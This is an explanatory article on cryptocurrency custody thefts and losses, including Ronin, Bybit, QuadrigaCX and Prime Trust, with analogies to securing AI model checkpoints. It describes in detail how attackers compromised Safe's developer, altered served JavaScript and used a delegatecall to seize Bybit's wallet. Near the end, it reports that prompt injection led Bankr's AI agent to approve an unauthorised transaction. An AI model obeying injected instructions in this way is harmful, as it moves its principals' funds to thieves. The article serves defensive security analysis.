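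The check works only if the thief can't alter the records. In September 2011 an intruder with write access to Mt. Gox's database inflated some account balances, withdrew about 77,500 bitcoins and erased most of the evidence. Someone with such access could hide a leak by adding false withdrawals to *W*, so an exchange should keep a second copy of its records on a separate system. The check also relies on theft reducing the owner's balance. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a checkpoint vault would have to count copies instead.

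### Why Mt. Gox didn't run the check

Karpelès told McCormack that the paper wallets were hard to audit. Following the advice of the time, he hadn't kept a list of their public keys, for fear that it would help a thief exploit a weak random number generator. The scheme that lets a connected server derive addresses from a single public key didn't exist yet. This is only a partial excuse, because the company could have saved the addresses as it used them. A system that pays coins into paper wallets must know their addresses, and every address that had received coins was on the public ledger anyway. The company did have software that warned Karpelès when coins stolen from another exchange, Bitcoinica, arrived at Mt. Gox, but it had nothing similar for its own coins.

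Secrecy probably mattered more. Karpelès and McCaleb had kept the theft of the 80,000 bitcoins quiet, and Karpelès says he made sure nobody else in the business knew how many were missing. Nilsson argues that keeping this secret ruled out proper audits, though Karpelès could still have checked privately. He believed fewer than 100,000 bitcoins were missing, but the real gap had passed that figure by the end of 2011. He may have known more than he admits. In McCormack (2019), *Kim Nilsson on His Investigation Into Mt. Gox*, Nilsson gives even odds that Karpelès was covering up the losses rather than naively assuming the coins were there.

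By Karpelès's account, the first full audit came in February 2014, after a warning about malleability led Mt. Gox to halt withdrawals. He scanned 200 to 300 sheets of paper over about a week and found little or nothing on most of them. On 7 March, a week after the bankruptcy filing, he checked an old-format wallet from before June 2011 and found about 200,000 bitcoins. BusinessTech's *Mt.Gox finds 200,000 "forgotten" bitcoins* (2014) reports that the company had thought this wallet was empty. Mt. Gox then lowered its estimate of missing coins to about 650,000, according to SecurityWeek.

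Reconciliation would have counted the forgotten coins as missing too, since they were in the records but not in any wallet anyone was checking. A gap therefore doesn't prove theft, but it is a reason to investigate. Gronager thinks Mt. Gox would never have gone bankrupt if Karpelès had found the 200,000 coins earlier. The coins would more likely have only delayed the bankruptcy, because the exchange owed its customers more than four times as many.

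## Approval by several people, and when it is not independent

At Coincheck one stolen key was enough to move everything, and anyone who photographed one of Mt. Gox's paper wallets could have spent the coins in it. Custodians now usually require several people to approve a transfer. This rule is written *t*-of-*n*, where *n* is the number of people who hold keys and *t*, the threshold, is the number who must approve. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a thief has to obtain two people's keys, and the owner can still make payments after losing one. Much of this protection disappears if a thief can get several keys in one break-in, as happened at the Ronin bridge in 2022.

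### Three ways to share control

In an on-chain multisig, each approver generates their own complete private key. The computers that run the blockchain reject a transfer unless it carries valid signatures from at least *t* of those keys. Bitcoin's rules support this directly, while Ethereum users rely on a smart contract to count the signatures. No master key exists, so a thief has to collect enough of the separate keys. The ledger also shows which keys signed, which helps investigators afterwards.

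Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits one ordinary key into shares. It works because two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The line is *f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x*, so the holders receive *f*(1) = 1, *f*(2) = 6 and *f*(3) = 0.

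If the first and third holders meet, they know the line passes through (1, 1) and (3, 0). Twice the slope is therefore −1, which is the same as 10 modulo 11, so the slope is 5. Subtracting 5 from the first share gives −4, or 7 modulo 11, which is the secret. The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits that share with exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 0 fits with a slope of 1, and a secret of 1 fits with a slope of 0.

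For a higher threshold the owner uses a curve instead of a line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹

The secret *s* is the constant term, the other coefficients are random, and *t* points are just enough to determine the curve. A real key needs a prime larger than the key in place of 11.

Under Shamir's scheme, the whole key exists in one place at least twice, on the machine that splits it and on the machine that rebuilds it. Malware on either machine can copy the key without involving the holders. Whoever runs the second machine could also keep a copy and would then no longer need the other holders. The scheme therefore suits backups, which people rarely use, better than daily payments. Blockchain Commons (2026), a group that develops open standards for wallets, recommends that individuals combine the scheme with multisig by keeping two multisig keys on hardware devices, printing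 a third, and splitting the printed one into shares.

An AI developer could use Shamir's scheme for a checkpoint by encrypting the file and splitting the decryption key. This would have the same weakness, because somebody has to bring the key and the file together on one machine to release the checkpoint, and after that the threshold no longer restricts what happens to the weights. On-chain multisig has no direct equivalent for weights, because a copied weight file will run without any network checking signatures first.

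Threshold signatures avoid rebuilding the key. The arithmetic is easiest to see in Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin has accepted alongside ECDSA since 2021. A single signer with private key *k* picks a random number *u*, computes a hash *e* from the message, the public key and *uG*, and publishes *s* = *u* + *ek*. Suppose instead that two people hold *k*₁ and *k*₂, which add up to *k*, and each picks a random number, *u*₁ and *u*₂. They exchange *u*₁*G* and *u*₂*G*, which do not reveal *u*₁ or *u*₂, and both compute *e*. The first person calculates *u*₁ + *ek*₁, the second calculates *u*₂ + *ek*₂, and the two results add up to *s*. This produces a valid signature for *k* without any machine ever holding *k*.

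The holders can create the key the same way. Each picks a private number, multiplies it by *G*, publishes the result, and adds all the published points to get the shared public key. A *t*-of-*n* version uses shares like Shamir's and multiplies each partial result by a fixed weight before adding. Practical protocols also check for participants who cheat when choosing their numbers. ECDSA is harder to split because its formula, *s* = (*h* + *rk*)/*u*, divides one secret by another, so the holders can't just add their results. They need extra rounds of messages, which give programmers more chances to make a mistake.

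The whole key never has to exist if the custodian generates it as separate shares. Coinbase's *How to secure your Web3 Wallet* describes keys that are "born split", with one share at the company and one on the customer's phone, and says that nobody assembles the shares during generation or signing. If a custodian instead generates an ordinary key and splits it afterwards, a copy of the original may survive somewhere. On the ledger, a threshold signature looks like one person's signature, which saves fees and hides the custodian's arrangements from thieves. Because the ledger doesn't show who approved a transaction, the custodian needs its own reliable log of approvals.

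When a key holder leaves their job, the owner of a multisig wallet changes the contract's list of keys or moves the coins to a new address. With shares, the remaining holders can add a new random line, whose constant term is zero, to the original one. In the example above, adding 4*x* changes the shares from 1, 6 and 0 to 5, 3 and 1, and the secret is still 7. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong secret, but two old shares still give the right one, so the refresh works only if enough holders destroy their old shares.

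### What a threshold is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a thief gets any particular key within some period, and suppose that getting one key doesn't make the others easier to get. The chance that the thief gets at least *t* of the *n* keys is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *t* to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. With a 5-of-9 rule and an illustrative 5% for each key, this gives about 0.003%, or one chance in 30,000. A single key would have carried a risk of 5%, so the rule seems to have cut the risk by a factor of about 1,500.

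Suppose instead that one company keeps four of the nine keys on the same network, and that a thief who breaks in gets all four. The chance of a break-in is still 5%. The thief then needs just one of the other five keys, and the chance of getting one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Multiplying the two chances gives an overall risk of 1.1%, more than 300 times the first estimate. If a fifth key is also within reach of that network, the risk is 5%, the same as with a single key.

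Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and the formula's precision can make a rule look safer than it is. A custodian will probably learn more by asking which single events would expose *t* keys than by estimating *p* more precisely.

Keys can fail together even when their holders are unconnected. The Coldcard flaw could have weakened the keys of three people in three countries. To guard against this, *Towards new self custody best practices* (2026) recommended a 2-of-2 multisig with signing tools from two different makers, and seed words drawn from a bag by hand so that the randomness wouldn't depend on either maker. But separate devices don't help if the same false display deceives all the approvers.

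### The Ronin bridge

Ronin is a blockchain that the games company Sky Mavis created for the game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge. They sent coins to a contract on Ethereum, which held them, and received matching tokens on Ronin. To withdraw, they returned the tokens, and computers called validators signed the withdrawal. According to Forta Network's *DeFi targeted by State Sponsored Adversaries* (2022), the contract released the coins once five of the nine validators had signed. Validators have to sign at all hours, so their keys were online, which made the bridge in effect a very large hot wallet with a 5-of-9 rule.

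Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis's April 2022 postmortem, describes how the rule failed. Sky Mavis employees were under constant spear-phishing attack, in which messages are designed to trick a particular person, and one employee was fooled. The attacker used that employee's access to get into the company's systems and from there to the validators. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, one short of the threshold.

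The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a community organisation with its own validator. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could cope with, and it asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO allowlisted Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March the attacker, now inside Sky Mavis's systems, used the server that handled free transactions to obtain the DAO's signature.

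In two withdrawals on 23 March 2022, the attacker took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. Forta Network valued the theft at more than $550 million, while The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) put it at $600 million. Most of the gap is probably due to a rise in the price of ether over the following days. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea.

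Sky Mavis's statements conflict on whether the attacker ever had the DAO's key. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first disclosure, refers to five hacked private keys but also says that the attacker got the DAO's signature through the server. If the second description is right, the key may never have left the DAO's machine. The intruders at Binance in 2026 also seem to have got withdrawals signed without stealing a key. An auditor who asked in early 2022 who held Ronin's keys would have counted the DAO as independent of Sky Mavis. Asking who could get a signature from each key would have shown that five signatures could be obtained through Sky Mavis's network.

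Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days, during which customers deposited several thousand more ether that the attacker could presumably have taken too. Staff discovered the loss on 29 March, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company admitted it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. Forta Network says its software raised two alerts on the day of the theft, one for an unusually high transaction fee and another, minutes later, for the size of the transfer. Forta sells monitoring, and it concedes that both alerts are noisy in general, so they don't prove that anyone would have acted in time. But an hourly comparison of the contract's balance with the tokens issued on Ronin would have revealed the loss that afternoon.

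Sky Mavis paused the bridge and raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. It had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network and couldn't be relied on to sign. If each validator is unavailable 2% of the time, independently of the others, an 8-of-9 rule blocks withdrawals for nearly five days a year, while a 5-of-9 rule almost never does. But suppose a break-in at Sky Mavis has a 5% chance of happening and still yields five signatures. Under the new rule, the attacker also needs three of the other four. If each of those has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the overall risk of theft falls from 5% to about 0.002%.

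Within two days, Sky Mavis had replaced all its old validators and was moving to infrastructure separate from the compromised systems. It blamed the theft on having too few validators. By the time of the postmortem it had 11, with plans for 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. Sky Mavis wrote in the postmortem that adding validators fixed the vulnerability, which is odd, since removing the old permission was a more direct remedy. More validators help if separate organisations run them on separate systems. If one company's network could reach 50 out of 90, a thief who broke into it would still have a majority. Forta Network counted ten validators in April, four of them still run by Sky Mavis.

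Other changes dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. Sky Mavis promised work-only devices for staff, better training against phishing, and checks on every connection, including those from inside its own network. On the new bridge, withdrawals as large as the stolen ones would need a person's approval. The company also offered rewards of up to $1 million for reports of security flaws and commissioned two outside audits. The audits took longer than expected, and the reopening moved from the end of April to 28 June. To repay users, Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors led by Binance and added its own money.

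### Too many keys to lose

Requiring every signature gives the most protection against theft, but the owner then loses access if even one key is lost to a fire, a forgotten password or a resignation. The table below assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 2% chance of being lost by its holder, and that all these events are independent. The owner loses access when fewer than the *t* required keys remain.

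| Rule | Thief gets enough keys | Owner loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 2% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.013% | 5.9% |

Compared with 2-of-3, the 3-of-3 rule makes theft 58 times less likely and loss about 50 times more likely. The 2-of-3 rule makes both theft and loss less likely than a single key does, which helps to explain its popularity. The right choice also depends on which outcome is worse. For an exchange, the two risks deserve similar weight, because customers lose the same amount whether their coins are stolen or can no longer be reached.

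Advice to individuals reflects the same tension. *Towards new self custody best practices*, which appeared days after the Coldcard thefts, favours 2-of-2. Blockchain Commons thinks people who hold their own coins should worry mainly about loss, so it adds a third key. The 2-of-2 advice is reasonable only if the owner keeps good backups of both seeds, and each backup could also be stolen.

#### QuadrigaCX

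The most famous story of lost keys is probably false. After QuadrigaCX's founder, Gerald Cotten, died, many people assumed that most of the missing coins were locked in wallets only he could open. Staff at the Ontario Securities Commission spent about ten months examining trading records, blockchain data and emails, and concluded in *QuadrigaCX* (2020) that Cotten had lost or spent most of the assets before he died.

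The exchange owed 215 million Canadian dollars to more than 76,000 customers, and the bankruptcy trustee could find only 46 million. Of the missing 169 million, Cotten had lost about 115 million by trading against his own customers. He used accounts under false names, such as "Chris Markay", and credited them with dollars and coins that didn't exist. A customer who bought a fake bitcoin from him was entitled to withdraw a real one, even after the price rose, and Cotten paid for it with other customers' deposits. He lost another 28 million of their money on other exchanges. Staff attributed 2 million to living and travel costs and 1 million to operating losses, and could not fully account for the remaining 23 million.

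QuadrigaCX did lose access to some coins, but this happened 18 months before Cotten's death. In June 2017 a coding error trapped more than 67,000 ether, worth about 10 million Canadian dollars at the time of the report. The findings are the staff's opinion, and no court or tribunal has tested them. The staff also did not examine Cotten's encrypted devices, so he may have left a wallet that nobody has found. That wallet would have to be implausibly large for the original story to be true, because the trading losses alone explain about two thirds of the shortfall.

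In 2018 Cotten wrote in an email that customers' coins were in "secure and offline multi-signature wallets". But he had been the only person in control of the coins since 2016, and kept most of them in hot wallets and on other exchanges. A second approver might have stopped him from sending customers' coins to his own accounts elsewhere, but only by checking the destinations independently. Cotten once told a contractor that an address was QuadrigaCX's cold storage when it was his own deposit address at another exchange.

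Even a diligent approver would have struggled to catch the largest fraud. It began with false entries in the company's internal records, which someone could change without a wallet key. Customers then made genuine requests to withdraw what they were owed according to those records. Reconciling the records with the assets the company controlled would have exposed the shortfall, but from 2016 the company kept no proper accounts of those assets.

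#### Prime Trust

Prime Trust, an American company that held coins for other cryptocurrency businesses, locked itself out of one of its cold wallets. *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*, from the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, describes what happened, based largely on the company's own disclosures. In March 2018 Prime Trust created several cold wallets, including one it called the 98f Wallet after the last characters of its address. In 2019 it began moving its coins to a platform run by another company, Fireblocks, intending to retire the old wallets, and by early 2020 it believed the move was complete. In January 2021 it mistakenly gave customers deposit addresses for the 98f Wallet, and some of them sent coins there.

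Nobody noticed the problem until December 2021, when a customer asked for more ether than Prime Trust had at Fireblocks. Staff traced the shortage to the old wallet and found that they couldn't open it. According to 404 Media's *'The Wallet Event'*, which quotes the interim chief executive's bankruptcy filing, approvers needed physical hardware devices to sign. The company had also lost the steel into which it had etched its backup phrases. Prime Trust spent $76.4 million on ether to cover customer withdrawals. In August 2023 the coins in the wallet were worth only $38.9 million, probably because the price of ether had fallen sharply.

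Unlock Blockchain reports that the wallet required multiple signatures as well as the devices. Blockworks' *Prime Core fell victim to mismanagement, felt ‘ripple effect’ from crypto winter* treats the multiple signers as a security failing, which seems wrong, since the problem was that nobody could sign. The 0.12% in the table is valid only if holders lose their keys independently. Prime Trust seems to have lost every means of access to one wallet, perhaps because staff saw no reason to look after the keys to a wallet they thought was empty. Independence matters as much for preventing loss as for preventing theft, because backups kept in the same place can be forgotten or lost together.

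Besides losing the wallet, the company had lost money when the Terra cryptocurrency collapsed, and the court found that it had mixed customers' money with its own so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. It filed for bankruptcy in August 2023, and SIFMA's *Motion of Amici Curiae for Leave to File a Brief* (2026) shows that a trust set up in the bankruptcy was still suing a former business partner almost three years later.

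A small test would have revealed the missing keys before any customer used the reissued addresses. *Towards new self custody best practices* advises individuals to send a little money into a new wallet and back out before storing more there. A custodian needs to repeat the test because devices can break and people can leave later. An AI developer that split the decryption key for an old checkpoint among five employees would also need to test repeatedly that the key still works, because a few resignations could leave the file intact but unreadable.

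## Knowing what one approves: the signing interface and the Bybit theft

A high approval threshold protects a wallet only if the approvers can recognise a bad transaction. On 21 February 2025, three signers for the exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from its cold wallet for ether. The message they signed gave thieves control of the whole wallet, and within three minutes the thieves had taken about $1.5 billion.

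An approval is informed if a device that the attacker doesn't control shows the approver the exact action they are signing. In blind signing, the approver signs a transaction whose real content the signing device doesn't show in readable form. Even if the device is safe, an approver who sees only a string of code has to trust whoever supplied it. A clear description may also be false if the attacker controls the screen.

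Thieves can get a valid signature by stealing a key or by deceiving the person who holds it, and a defence against one often doesn't prevent the other. Chainflip, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, lost about $12.6 million to stolen keys on 21 November 2026. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which relies mostly on Chainflip's own report, describes how the attacker registered as a validator for the minimum deposit and connected to the existing validators. A flaw in a networking library then let the attacker run code on their machines and extract their shares of the vault keys. The thief's transactions carried valid signatures that the network had never requested. No approver was looking at a screen, so a better display wouldn't have helped. At Bybit, by contrast, investigators found no sign of a stolen key.

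The same deception could work on someone who approves the release of a model checkpoint. The screen might show a request to copy a retired model to an internal test machine, while the software behind it copies a different file to a different place.

### The break-in at Safe

Bybit kept the ether in a multisig contract from Safe, a widely used wallet provider. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), the transaction used in the theft carried signatures from three of the wallet's six signers. The signers kept their keys on Ledger hardware wallets. To make a payment, a signer opened Safe's website in a browser. The page prepared the transaction, sent it to the Ledger for signing and passed the signature to Safe's server, which collected signatures until there were enough.

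The attackers started with one of Safe's developers. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* summarises the preliminary report that Safe published on 6 March, after an investigation with the security company Mandiant. On 4 February, a software project on the developer's Mac contacted a malicious domain registered two days earlier. The project's name, given in Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, suggests that it posed as a stock-investment simulator. Safe suspected that someone had tricked the developer into running it. In September 2024, the same group had used Telegram to get a developer at an exchange to help fix a similar project.

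Safe hosted its website on Amazon Web Services (AWS), where its developers had to confirm their identity with a second factor every 12 hours. The attackers tried and failed to register their own device as a second factor. They then used malware on the Mac to copy session tokens, which show AWS that a user has already logged in, and used them while the sessions lasted. They operated in Safe's AWS account from 5 to 17 February, keeping to the developer's working hours to avoid attention.

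On 19 February they altered a file of JavaScript, the code that a website sends to each visitor's browser. *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* (Richardson, 2025) gives the time of the change as 15:29:25 UTC, citing investigators from Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that Bybit had engaged. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) describes Sygnia's evidence. Public web archives had saved the file twice that day, once in its original form and once with the malicious code. The browsers of all three signers had also kept copies of the altered version. Two minutes after the malicious transaction, someone uploaded clean files to Safe's storage, but the copies in the archives and browsers remained.

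Bybit had an interest in blaming its supplier, so a report from firms it hired needs outside support. This report has it, because anyone could inspect the web archives and Safe confirmed that attackers had compromised its developer's machine. The evidence that Bybit's own systems were clean is weaker because it consists of two interim investigations that found no intrusion.

The altered code stayed inactive for nearly two days. It took effect only for two wallets, Bybit's and one that Hacken's *Bybit Hack* identifies as the attackers' own test wallet. Everybody else could use Safe as usual, so no other customer had a reason to complain.

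In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the wallet team said that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its website and services. This is plausible for the website, because the attackers left its source code alone and changed the copy served to browsers from Safe's storage. An audit of the source code would not have revealed that change.

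### What the signers saw and what they signed

On 21 February, Bybit began a routine refill of a warm wallet with ether from the cold wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, by Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) of the security company NCC Group, describes how the altered code worked. The code waited for a signer to approve the transfer and saved a copy of the genuine transaction. It then sent a different one to the signer's wallet. When the signature came back, the code restored the genuine details and attached the signature to them. The next signer therefore saw the original transfer waiting for approval, and the code made the same substitution again.

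The table compares NCC's example of a normal Bybit transfer with the transaction that the devices signed.

| Field | Normal transfer | What the devices signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's own wallet | A contract the attackers had written |
| Amount | 60,000 ether | 0 |
| Data | Empty | An instruction named "transfer" |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |

According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that Safe's page displayed a legitimate transaction while the malicious data went to the Ledger. The public record is less clear about what the Ledgers displayed. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers blind-signed, trusting the web page. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who also thinks they approved without checking the full details on the device. The Block's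 *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Changpeng Zhao, the former head of Binance, asked at the time whether the devices couldn't show the transaction or the signers hadn't verified it properly. The answer would determine whether Bybit's equipment or its procedure was at fault.

Signers might have missed the fraud even if their devices had displayed every field. Rivas and colleagues tested the two messages in a browser wallet and on a Trezor, another make of hardware wallet, and found them easy to confuse. Addresses are 40 hexadecimal characters, and the data field is longer. Bybit had also signed a genuine delegatecall on 14 January to move some tokens, so the last row of the table might not have alarmed anyone. The amount was a better clue, because people who think they are moving thousands of ether should stop if their device shows an amount of zero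 and they read it.

Safe's server could also have detected the attack. The malicious code sent it the genuine transaction details with a signature for a different transaction, and a simple calculation would have shown that the two didn't match. Rivas and colleagues infer that the server accepted them anyway. They found that Safe added this check after the theft, which casts some doubt on the statement that outside researchers had found nothing wrong in the code of Safe's services.

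### How one transaction gave away the wallet

The transaction changed the rules for moving Bybit's coins without moving any of them. CryptoSlate instead writes that the thieves changed the address to which Bybit was sending the $1.5 billion, and Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* also describes a change of destination. If the thieves had only redirected the transfer, Bybit would have lost only the amount it meant to move to the warm wallet.

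Bybit's wallet consisted of two contracts. A short one, called a proxy, held the coins and had almost no rules of its own. Slot 0, the first position in its storage, contained the address of the second contract, and the proxy ran whatever code was at that address. The second contract was Safe's, and it required three signatures for every transaction.

One contract can call another in two ways. With an ordinary call, the second contract runs its own code and changes only its own storage. With a delegatecall, the second contract's code runs on the first contract's storage and can overwrite it. Safe's contract allowed both if enough signers agreed.

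The attackers had published a contract with a function called "transfer", which took an address and an amount, like the standard function for sending tokens. It ignored the amount and wrote the address into storage slot 0. When Bybit's wallet ran this function by delegatecall, it replaced the address of Safe's contract with that of another contract by the attackers. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' code. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) found in *The Bybit Incident* that this code included functions for sweeping out the funds.

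Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* puts the triggering transaction at 14:13:35 UTC, and CertiK puts the draining of the wallet at 14:16:11, 156 seconds later. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so the gap matches Curvegrid's count of 13 blocks.

### Why every signature was valid

For Safe's contract, the hash that each approver's device signs is roughly

*h* = hash(destination, amount, data, operation, serial number)

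along with the wallet's address and a few settings for fees. When somebody submits a transaction, the contract calculates *h* from the submitted details and checks that three authorised keys have signed it. Each Ledger had received the malicious details, calculated *h* from them and signed it. The attackers then submitted those same details with the three signatures, and everything matched.

The signatures proved that three authorised keys had approved that exact message, but not that the people holding the keys had understood it. A contract checks only the submitted details and the signatures, and has no access to what a signer's screen shows. All three signers had loaded the same altered file, so requiring more signatures would probably not have stopped the theft unless one of the additional signers had used something other than Safe's page.

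The attackers also submitted the transaction themselves. Safe's contract lets anyone do this once the signatures exist, and Safe's server made the signatures public. The signed and unsigned transactions therefore have to be compared before the last signature, because comparing them just before broadcasting, as Hong Kong's regulator suggests, would have been too late.

Barda and colleagues see a weakness in how Safe gathers signatures outside the blockchain, and contrast it with voting on the blockchain. Votes there would have made each approval public as it happened, so a program at Bybit could have raised an alarm after the first one. But the signers would still have needed software to vote, and a false page could have altered a vote as easily as a signature.

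### Attribution and aftermath

Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor. The notice lists Ethereum addresses that had held the stolen funds and asks exchanges to block them, but doesn't explain how the FBI reached its conclusion. An independent investigator known as ZachXBT also linked the theft to North Korea by tracing test transactions and connected wallets. Mandiant found that domains used in the attack on Safe belonged to a group it associates with TraderTraitor. Press reports often attribute the theft to Lazarus Group, which the FBI blamed for the Ronin theft.

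Estimates of the loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, probably because the prices of the stolen coins were changing. Most of the loss was 401,347 ether, and the rest was tokens representing ether that owners had locked up to earn rewards.

Bybit told customers that they wouldn't lose anything and borrowed money to cover the shortfall, but many withdrew their funds anyway. The main public report on North Korean thefts puts these withdrawals at $4 million, which must be an error, because the headline of the article it cites gives more than $4 billion. On 27 February, six days after losing $1.5 billion, Bybit (2025) announced that it "is and remains 100% secure", since investigators had found no intrusion into its own systems. But Bybit had chosen to rely on Safe's page to show its signers what they were approving, so for practical purposes the page was part of its security. The company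 had moved most of its remaining funds out of Safe wallets on the day of the theft.

### WazirX, Radiant Capital and DMM Bitcoin

Before the Bybit theft, approvers elsewhere also seem to have signed something other than what they saw. On the day of the theft, *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, grouped it with the thefts from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024 and the lending service Radiant Capital that October. It argued that in all three cases the attackers had infected the computers of the people managing the funds and changed what those people saw. Bybit's false display actually came from Safe's storage, though infected computers were a reasonable first guess. The difference affects the choice of defence, because a new laptop would have protected a signer whose old one was infected, but at Bybit it would have downloaded the same altered file.

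WazirX lost about $235 million. The Daily Hodl (2025), summarising a report by several governments, attributes the theft to "rigged smart contracts". That would make it similar to the Bybit theft, where the signers also approved a change to a contract while believing they were approving something routine. How the attackers got in is disputed. The governments' report lists Liminal Custody, which supplied WazirX's wallet software, among the providers that the attackers compromised. Liminal has contested this, and Trail of Bits blamed the computers used to manage the funds. Depending on which account is right, WazirX's signers were relying on either a compromised supplier or compromised machines of their own.

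Attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital. According to Trail of Bits, the signers' own computers showed them something different from what they were approving.

DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, lost $308 million on 31 May 2024. The attackers got in through Ginco, its wallet software provider, and The Daily Hodl reports that they used a fake job test. In December 2024, American and Japanese investigators said the intruders had probably altered a genuine transfer request from a DMM employee. Their account does not establish what, if anything, the approvers saw on their screens. DMM closed down after the theft. WazirX, which had lost 45% of its users' assets, stopped normal operations.

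### How much money these failures cost

Most estimates of cryptocurrency losses come from companies that sell protection against them. An exception is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), from 11 governments that track North Korea's evasion of UN sanctions. It attributes thefts of $1.19 billion to North Korea in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The Bybit theft accounts for 89% of the nine-month figure. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports a later American estimate of another $400 million in three months, which brought the total for 2025 to more than $2 billion.

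The governments have no product to sell, but they worked with two companies that do, Chainalysis and Mandiant. They counted only thefts they could attribute with high certainty, so the true total may be higher. Some of the attributions may also be wrong. Protos' *North Korea stole $2.8B in crypto hacks since 2024, report* relays objections from Taylor Monahan, a security researcher. The figures also leave out thefts by thieves from other countries, so they aren't a total for the industry.

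The team attributed $2.84 billion stolen between January 2024 and September 2025 to North Korea. About $2 billion of that, or around 70%, came from Bybit, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, three of the 40 thefts on the team's list. The team concluded that in each of these three cases the attackers got in through a company that supplied custody services to the exchange. Even if Liminal is right about WazirX, the other two thefts account for 62% of the total.

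The available figures for 2026 come from Blockaid, which sells security tools. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* reports that Blockaid counted 212 incidents and $1.1 billion in losses between January and June. Faults in code caused nearly four out of five incidents, but about $790 million of the losses came from what Blockaid calls privileged key misuse. That category combines stolen keys with deceived key holders, so the figures don't show which is the bigger problem. The theft from Binance in October was nearly six times Blockaid's total for the half-year. It seems to have involved neither stolen keys nor deceived key holders, since the intruders could submit withdrawals to a system that signed them.

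In May, in one of the smaller thefts in Blockaid's count, hackers got an AI agent run by a company called Bankr to approve an unauthorised transaction worth about $216,000. They used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. An AI approver needs trustworthy information about what it is approving as much as a person does, and attackers can also use that information to give it instructions.

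### Would the proposed remedies have stopped the theft?

#### Readable signing

The most direct remedy is for the signing device to show the transaction in words. An Ethereum standard called EIP-712 makes this partly possible. Wallets using it sign messages with labelled fields, and a device that supports it can show each field instead of a bare hash. Safe already used EIP-712 messages, so Bybit's signers could have seen an unfamiliar destination and an amount of zero on a device that displayed the fields.

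The standard doesn't help much with the data field, which can contain a second instruction in code. Rivas and colleagues want new standards that can translate these nested instructions. Translation alone might have made matters worse at Bybit, because the attackers had named their function "transfer" and a simple translator would have shown the signers a transfer of zero tokens. A useful screen would have shown a warning that they were letting an unknown contract rewrite the wallet.

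Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a less flexible wallet contract that only sent ether and tokens, with no delegatecall to arbitrary contracts. Its messages would have been short enough for any device to display in full, and this particular takeover would have been impossible no matter what the signers approved.

Readable signing also depends on approvers reading what the device shows. Suppose each of three approvers checks the device carefully half the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them catches a false transaction is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. With blind signing, each approver has almost no chance of catching it, so adding more approvers barely helps. Real approvers probably do worse than 87.5%, because the third to sign tends to assume that the first two checked. Readable signing would probably have stopped the theft, though a tired signer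 who had seen a delegatecall the month before could still have let it through.

#### Recomputing the hash

Devices that can't show a transaction in words often show its hash instead. An approver can check the hash by entering the intended destination, amount and other details into a program on another computer, which calculates the hash the device should display. If the two hashes differ, the approver doesn't sign.

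This check would have stopped the Bybit theft. The genuine transfer and the malicious transaction had different hashes, and the substitution in the browser couldn't affect a calculation on another machine. The check would have worked even if the signers had copied the details from Safe's page, because the page was showing the genuine transfer.

The check would have failed if the thieves had stored the malicious transaction on Safe's server and the second program had fetched its details from there, because both hashes would have agreed. The details should come from the person who asked for the transfer, by a route that doesn't involve the wallet provider. Approvers also have to compare all 64 characters of the hash, because people tend to look at only the first few and the last few. An attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts (16⁸) to match eight chosen characters, changing some unimportant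 setting each time, and a modern computer can do that quickly.

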